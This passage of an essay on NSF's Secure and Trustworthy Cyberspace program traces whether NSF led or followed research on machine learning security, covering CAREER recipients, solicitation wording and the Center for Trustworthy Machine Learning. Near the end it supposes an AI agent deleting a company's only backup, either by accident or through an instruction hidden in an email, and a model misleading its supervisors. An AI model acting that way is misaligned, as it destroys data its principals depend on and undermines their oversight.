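Companies also funded Gong, who received IBM faculty awards in 2020 and 2023 and a Facebook research award in 2021, according to Duke University. Industry laboratories probably mattered more through their research and products than through such funding. In 2016, Google researchers published the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy, and academics have built on it since. Li's and Mittal's groups later drew attention by finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and these weaknesses mattered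 because many people used the models. As machine learning spread, almost everyone who already worked on its security gained readers, with or without an NSF award.

University start-up money can pay a professor's first students before any grant arrives. In the 1999 survey, more than 85% of department heads said they provided new faculty with computers, laboratory space and similar support, and did so equally for CAREER recipients and others. Start-up support is therefore a poor explanation for differences within a department, but it could explain much of the difference between rich and poor departments.

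Private philanthropy is the weakest of these explanations for the older recipients' influence. Schmidt Sciences now features Li in its program on trustworthy AI, but Li's road sign attack and CAREER award came first.

### Whether the recipients form a cohort

"Cohort" is a doubtful word for the recipients because some of their awards didn't overlap. Mittal's ended in January 2021, before Li's began, and Tianhao Wang and Zhao won theirs in 2026. CAREER awards also forbid co-leaders, so two recipients can't share one.

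Some recipients have ties to one another, but the clearest ones are older than the awards. In 2014, before either had a CAREER award, Gong and Mittal published a paper together on detecting fake accounts. Dawn Song of UC Berkeley supervised Gong's doctorate and co-wrote Li's stop sign paper. Shared training and interests explain these ties better than the awards do.

Shared grants offer little more evidence. Gong's SaTC grant on prompt injection is a joint project with Penn State, but it is an ordinary research grant that began seven years after the CAREER award. In the 1999 survey, 44% of CAREER recipients had partners at other US universities, compared with 36% of faculty who had never applied. These partners were not necessarily other recipients.

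SaTC's meetings of principal investigators are the most plausible way the program could have brought recipients together. Ting Wang, for example, presented a poster at the 2022 meeting. But the meetings are for SaTC projects of every kind, and attendance doesn't show that recipients began working together there. About two-fifths of CAREER's first recipients asked NSF to support more meetings among awardees.

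Research on prizes gives some reason to expect an effect. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) reports that computer scientists work with more fellow prizewinners after winning a prize, and that the increase is largest for those who win early. Early winners averaged 25 collaborators before the prize and more than 250 after it. Much of that rise must be due to the longer period after the prize, because someone who wins early has had only a few years to find collaborators beforehand and may have decades afterwards. The finding also may not apply to the SaTC awards, which are five-year research grants rather than prizes.

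A fair test for SaTC would count joint papers among recipients before and after their awards, and compare the change with the change among similar security researchers without awards. If the recipients' joint work grew faster, it would be reasonable to call them a cohort. The ties described above are not enough to justify the term, since most of them could have formed without SaTC.

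## Whether NSF led or followed the research agenda

Even if no award changed anyone's career, SaTC could have shaped machine learning security by influencing which questions researchers worked on. This is called agenda-setting, and it differs from funding work already under way.

### Three accounts and the order each predicts

If NSF led, it named a topic in a solicitation before many researchers worked on the topic, and proposals, awards and papers followed. In that case, there should be few SaTC awards on the topic before the solicitation and clearly more a year or two later.

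If NSF followed the research agenda, researchers published on machine learning security first and won grants for it under general wording about security, and NSF added the topic to its list only afterwards. Awards made before NSF listed the topic are the best evidence that it followed.

A third possibility is that something else influenced both NSF and researchers, such as a popular new product, a White House plan or a military research program. Researchers' interests and NSF's wording would then change at about the same time, and researchers without NSF money would take up the topic as quickly as those with it.

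The order of events can't prove any of these accounts. A program officer might encourage a topic in conversation for years before NSF puts it in writing, and researchers might choose a topic because they expect NSF to want it. But the order can rule out some explanations, since a solicitation can't have prompted a proposal that NSF received three years earlier.

### Attacks and privacy leaks before NSF named them

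By 2004, computer scientists were studying how to fool spam filters. The paper that made adversarial examples famous came in December 2013, when Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, to infer facts about a patient's genes. They called this model inversion. In 2016 Reza Shokri and colleagues showed how to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, an attack now known as membership inference.

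NSF didn't mention attacks on learning systems in its solicitations from those years. In 2014 it invited work on trustworthy computing, including cryptography, algorithms and software, and in 2015 it added hardware and big data analytics. Both lists were broad enough to cover almost any serious security project, and in both solicitations NSF described an intelligent adversary who learns and adapts.

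A University of Virginia group won a grant for *Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers*, which lists Yanjun Qi as principal investigator, with David Evans and Westley Weimer. According to CPS-VO, the project ran from September 2016 to August 2019 and was motivated by the growing use of machine learning to detect malware and network intrusions. A detector that works well on last year's malware may fail once criminals edit their programs to get past it. For instance, an attacker could keep adding harmless code to a malicious file until the detector passes it, without making the file any less harmful.

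The title of the Virginia grant begins with "TWC: Small", which helps date the proposal. TWC was the label for the trustworthy computing part of SaTC, and NSF dropped such labels in its 2016 solicitation, as Calvert (2017) told a meeting of SaTC's principal investigators in *Toward More Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*. The Virginia group therefore answered an earlier solicitation, most likely in November 2015, when NSF was taking proposals for small grants but had not asked for this work by name.

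Prateek Mittal's CAREER award, which funded work on detecting fake accounts as an adversarial learning problem, began seven months before the Virginia grant. Ting Wang's CRII grant on privacy in phone apps that use deep learning began in July 2016. Earlier SaTC awards on both subjects may well exist, because Calvert counted about 830 active grants in January 2017. An earlier award would strengthen the case that researchers took up these subjects before NSF changed its wording.

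In the 2016 solicitation, NSF mentioned machine learning as a tool for detecting harmful behavior, not as a target for attackers. NSF came closest to inviting research on attacks against machine learning under intrusion detection, where it asked for ways to detect attacks on "datasets, algorithms, software" and other parts of a system. A project on poisoned training data could have fit that description, but NSF probably didn't have one in mind.

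### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

NSF also made its largest commitment to the subject before the change in wording. In 2017 it invited proposals for Frontier projects, worth $5 million to $10 million over up to five years, on "grand challenge research areas in cybersecurity", and let applicants choose the challenge. The invitation's topic list included data science but not adversarial machine learning. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, the program's chapter in NSF's budget request for fiscal 2018, covered forensics, ethics, privacy-aware data mining and several other subjects, but not adversarial machine learning.

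In 2018, NSF announced the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, based at Penn State, as the headline award among more than 225 new projects. The center received $9.98 million of the $78.2 million total, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018). About 13% of the money therefore went to a single subject.

The center's members had helped create the field. Patrick McDaniel, its director, had published on attacks against neural networks in 2015. Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had co-written research on model inversion with Fredrikson, and David Evans had worked on the Virginia project. They proposed a subject they already worked on, and NSF funded it on a much larger scale.

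NSF had some influence before it chose a proposal. Applicants for a Frontier award had to discuss their idea with a named program officer before submitting it, and the officer could have encouraged some subjects and discouraged others. No public record shows what they discussed. NSF certainly decided the size of the award, though, and other researchers can see from a $10 million award that there is money in the subject. Funding one subject on that scale is a kind of agenda-setting, even if the idea came from the applicants.

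### The wording catches up in 2019

NSF still listed only "Data Science" in its 2018 solicitation. That August, MIT began its SaTC grant on adversarially robust learning. CPS-VO describes the grant as a response to the use of machine learning where safety or security is critical.

NSF promised a revised solicitation emphasizing the security of AI, including adversarial machine learning, in *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, part of the fiscal 2020 budget request sent to Congress in March 2019. In the revised solicitation, NSF renamed the topic "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and listed poisoned training data, altered inputs, threats from reusing models, and model inversion. By the 2024 solicitation, NSF had added membership inference to the list.

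The table gives the order for three subjects. Earlier awards may exist, so each award date is the latest possible date for SaTC's first award on that subject.

| Subject | Early well-known paper | SaTC was funding it by | NSF named it in a SaTC solicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 2013 | 2016 (Virginia) | 2019 |
| Model inversion | 2014 | 2025 (Shagufta Mehnaz) | 2019 |
| Generative AI | 2018 | 2018 (Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning) | Solicitation for 2024 |

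Papers on altered inputs came first, then the grants, and then NSF's naming of the topic, as would be expected if NSF followed the research agenda. The case of model inversion is less clear. Mehnaz's award came after NSF named that topic, but one award isn't enough to show that NSF's wording prompted it.

Outside pressure doesn't explain the Virginia grant well, but it might explain why NSF changed its wording in 2019 rather than in 2017. The federal government's plan for AI research discussed adversarial machine learning in October 2016. In February 2019, a month before NSF's budget request, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a program on defending AI against deception. NSF, DARPA and the White House may all have been reacting to the same papers.

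A count of awards would help to show whether the 2019 wording brought in more proposals. A researcher could sort every CAREER award with SaTC in its program listing by starting year, then search the titles and abstracts for "adversarial machine learning", "adversarial examples", "data poisoning", "backdoor", "model inversion", "membership inference" and "private learning". The researcher would have to read the matches, because "backdoor" can also refer to ordinary software, and calculate them as a share of all SaTC CAREER awards each year, because the total changes too.

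The awards described in this account can't replace that count. They are examples of machine learning security awards, so they don't show how many other awards SaTC made, and recent awards are easier to find because universities publicize them. Even a real rise after 2019 could reflect growth in the whole field. A better test would compare SaTC with Information Integration and Informatics, the program that made Xiaorui Liu's award. If the rise was equal in both programs, the SaTC wording probably had little to do with it.

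### Generative AI and the 2024 redesign

Researchers were working on the security risks of generative AI about five years before NSF added the topic to its solicitation. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model trained on emails could reveal credit card numbers from them. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, founded the same year, planned to study how attackers might abuse models that produce fake content.

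OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In its next SaTC solicitation, for 2024, NSF listed generative AI security as a new topic, alongside open-source software, quantum computing and supply chains. It asked for work on using generative AI to improve security, the risks it poses to security, and the security of generative AI systems themselves. Many researchers, including people with no SaTC funding, also turned to the subject after ChatGPT's release. In this case, I think that release best explains the timing, although researchers had identified some of the problems years before.

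NSF then made AI much more prominent. The 2024 solicitation had 16 research topics, one of which combined data science, machine learning and AI. SaTC 2.0 has five, and one of them is "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence". Besides adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning, the topic covers how attackers and defenders use AI.

In the SaTC 2.0 solicitation, NSF says the new design drew on federal plans for cybersecurity, privacy and AI research, and on a vision statement written by the research community.

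Joint workshops are one way researchers' ideas reach NSF. In 2021 NSF and the DFG, Germany's main research funder, brought senior researchers and officials together to identify gaps in research on cybersecurity and machine learning. The experts drafted a roadmap, then discussed it with a wider group at an online workshop that May, according to DFG and NSF. Five months later NSF (2021) issued a solicitation with revised topic descriptions, though it isn't clear that the workshop affected them. Workshops like this make it hard to tell whether NSF led or followed, because researchers supply the questions on a subject the funders chose.

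### What the rules steer toward

NSF has more obvious influence over what SaTC leaves out. From 2016 to 2024 it discouraged proposals that were mainly about offensive techniques (new ways to attack) if the work could harm existing systems. SaTC 2.0 excludes proposals focused on offensive techniques whether or not they could do harm, though "especially" if they could.

A strict reading of this rule would exclude a project whose only product is a better attack on language models. Yet NSF lists adversarial machine learning as a topic, and researchers can't test a defense without strong attacks. A proposal to develop an attack, use it to measure existing defenses and then build a better one should be acceptable. The rule therefore favors researchers who present attacks as part of a defense, and it probably affects how they write proposals more than the research they do.

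In 2018 and 2019, NSF asked for a threat model (a description of what the attacker wants and can do) only "if appropriate". SaTC 2.0 asks for a specific risk or threat in every research proposal. A risk need not involve an attacker, but for general reliability work with no malicious or deceptive threat, NSF suggests its core computing programs, Formal Methods in the Field (mathematical proofs about real systems), and Cyber-Physical Systems (machines such as cars and medical devices).

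This matters for research on AI systems that cause harm with no attacker. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to free up storage, and the agent deletes the only backup of the company's customer records, though nobody tricked it or tampered with its training. A project to prevent such accidents would fit poorly in SaTC 2.0, while a project on the agent deleting the backup because of an instruction hidden in an email would fit well, even if both recommended the same limits on what the agent may delete.

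Harder cases involve a model that misleads the people supervising it without having been trained to. A researcher could argue that this is a deceptive threat, with the model as the attacker. In the 2014 and 2015 solicitations, the adversary could be "human or software", which would have supported this argument. SaTC 2.0 has no such phrase, so reviewers and program officers would have to decide.

There is a good case for the boundary between security and reliability, because the two need different evidence. If a model fails on one input in a million and a factory uses it 1,000 times a day on ordinary inputs, it will fail about once every three years. An attacker with a copy of the model could test millions of inputs, find one that fails and use it every day. A project that measures average failure rates may be excellent reliability research and still provide no evidence about this attacker.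 SaTC's reviewers are also security specialists, and its budget could fund little work on each problem if it had to cover every way an AI system can go wrong.

That case depends on the other programs having money and on the work fitting their priorities. NSF has sometimes created a program for such work. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program on the safety of AI systems. The philanthropic organization Open Philanthropy partly funded the program, and so helped set NSF's agenda. Where no such program is open, a project on accidental harm has to compete with proposals from all of computing, while a similar project that involves an attacker has a dedicated program. Researchers who can describe their problem either way therefore have a reason to add an attacker.

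### Who decides after the changes of 2026

SaTC's record before 2026 may be a poor guide to its future. Program officers now have more discretion over reviews, so panels of outside researchers have less influence over which projects are chosen. If NSF also chooses more of the topics itself, it will be better able to lead the research agenda.

The unconfirmed figures for 2026 are about 6,100 new grants across NSF, some 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024, and about $1 billion held centrally. They cover all of NSF, so they don't show how many grants SaTC lost. If they are right, they matter for the research agenda because NSF's leaders can direct the central money to subjects they choose, without first committing it to standing programs like SaTC. Applicants also have more reason to match their proposals to NSF's stated priorities when grants are scarce.

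SaTC's planned spending had shrunk before then. NSF expected to spend $69 million a year under the 2024 solicitation and $60 million under SaTC 2.0, a cut of 13%. The expected number of awards may not have changed. The 2024 solicitation gives a total of 90, but its categories (15 education, 35 small and 25 medium grants) add up to 75, the same number expected under SaTC 2.0.

SaTC 2.0 also gives NSF a quicker way to set topics. Its Seedling grants, worth up to $300,000 over two years, are only for subjects that NSF announces in separate letters. A letter could request work on attacks on AI agents, for example, without NSF having to rewrite the solicitation. If proposals on a subject were rare before a letter and increased soon after it, that would be much better evidence that NSF led research than anything in the record from 2014 to 2024.

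New faculty have more at stake in the future of CAREER, especially now that CRII has closed. Reports that the White House proposed ending CAREER are unconfirmed, and a budget proposal would not end the program by itself, because Congress decides NSF's funding. CAREER is still open to proposals. For now, a new professor can still propose a topic that NSF hasn't named, as the Virginia group did in 2015, but may be less likely to get funded.
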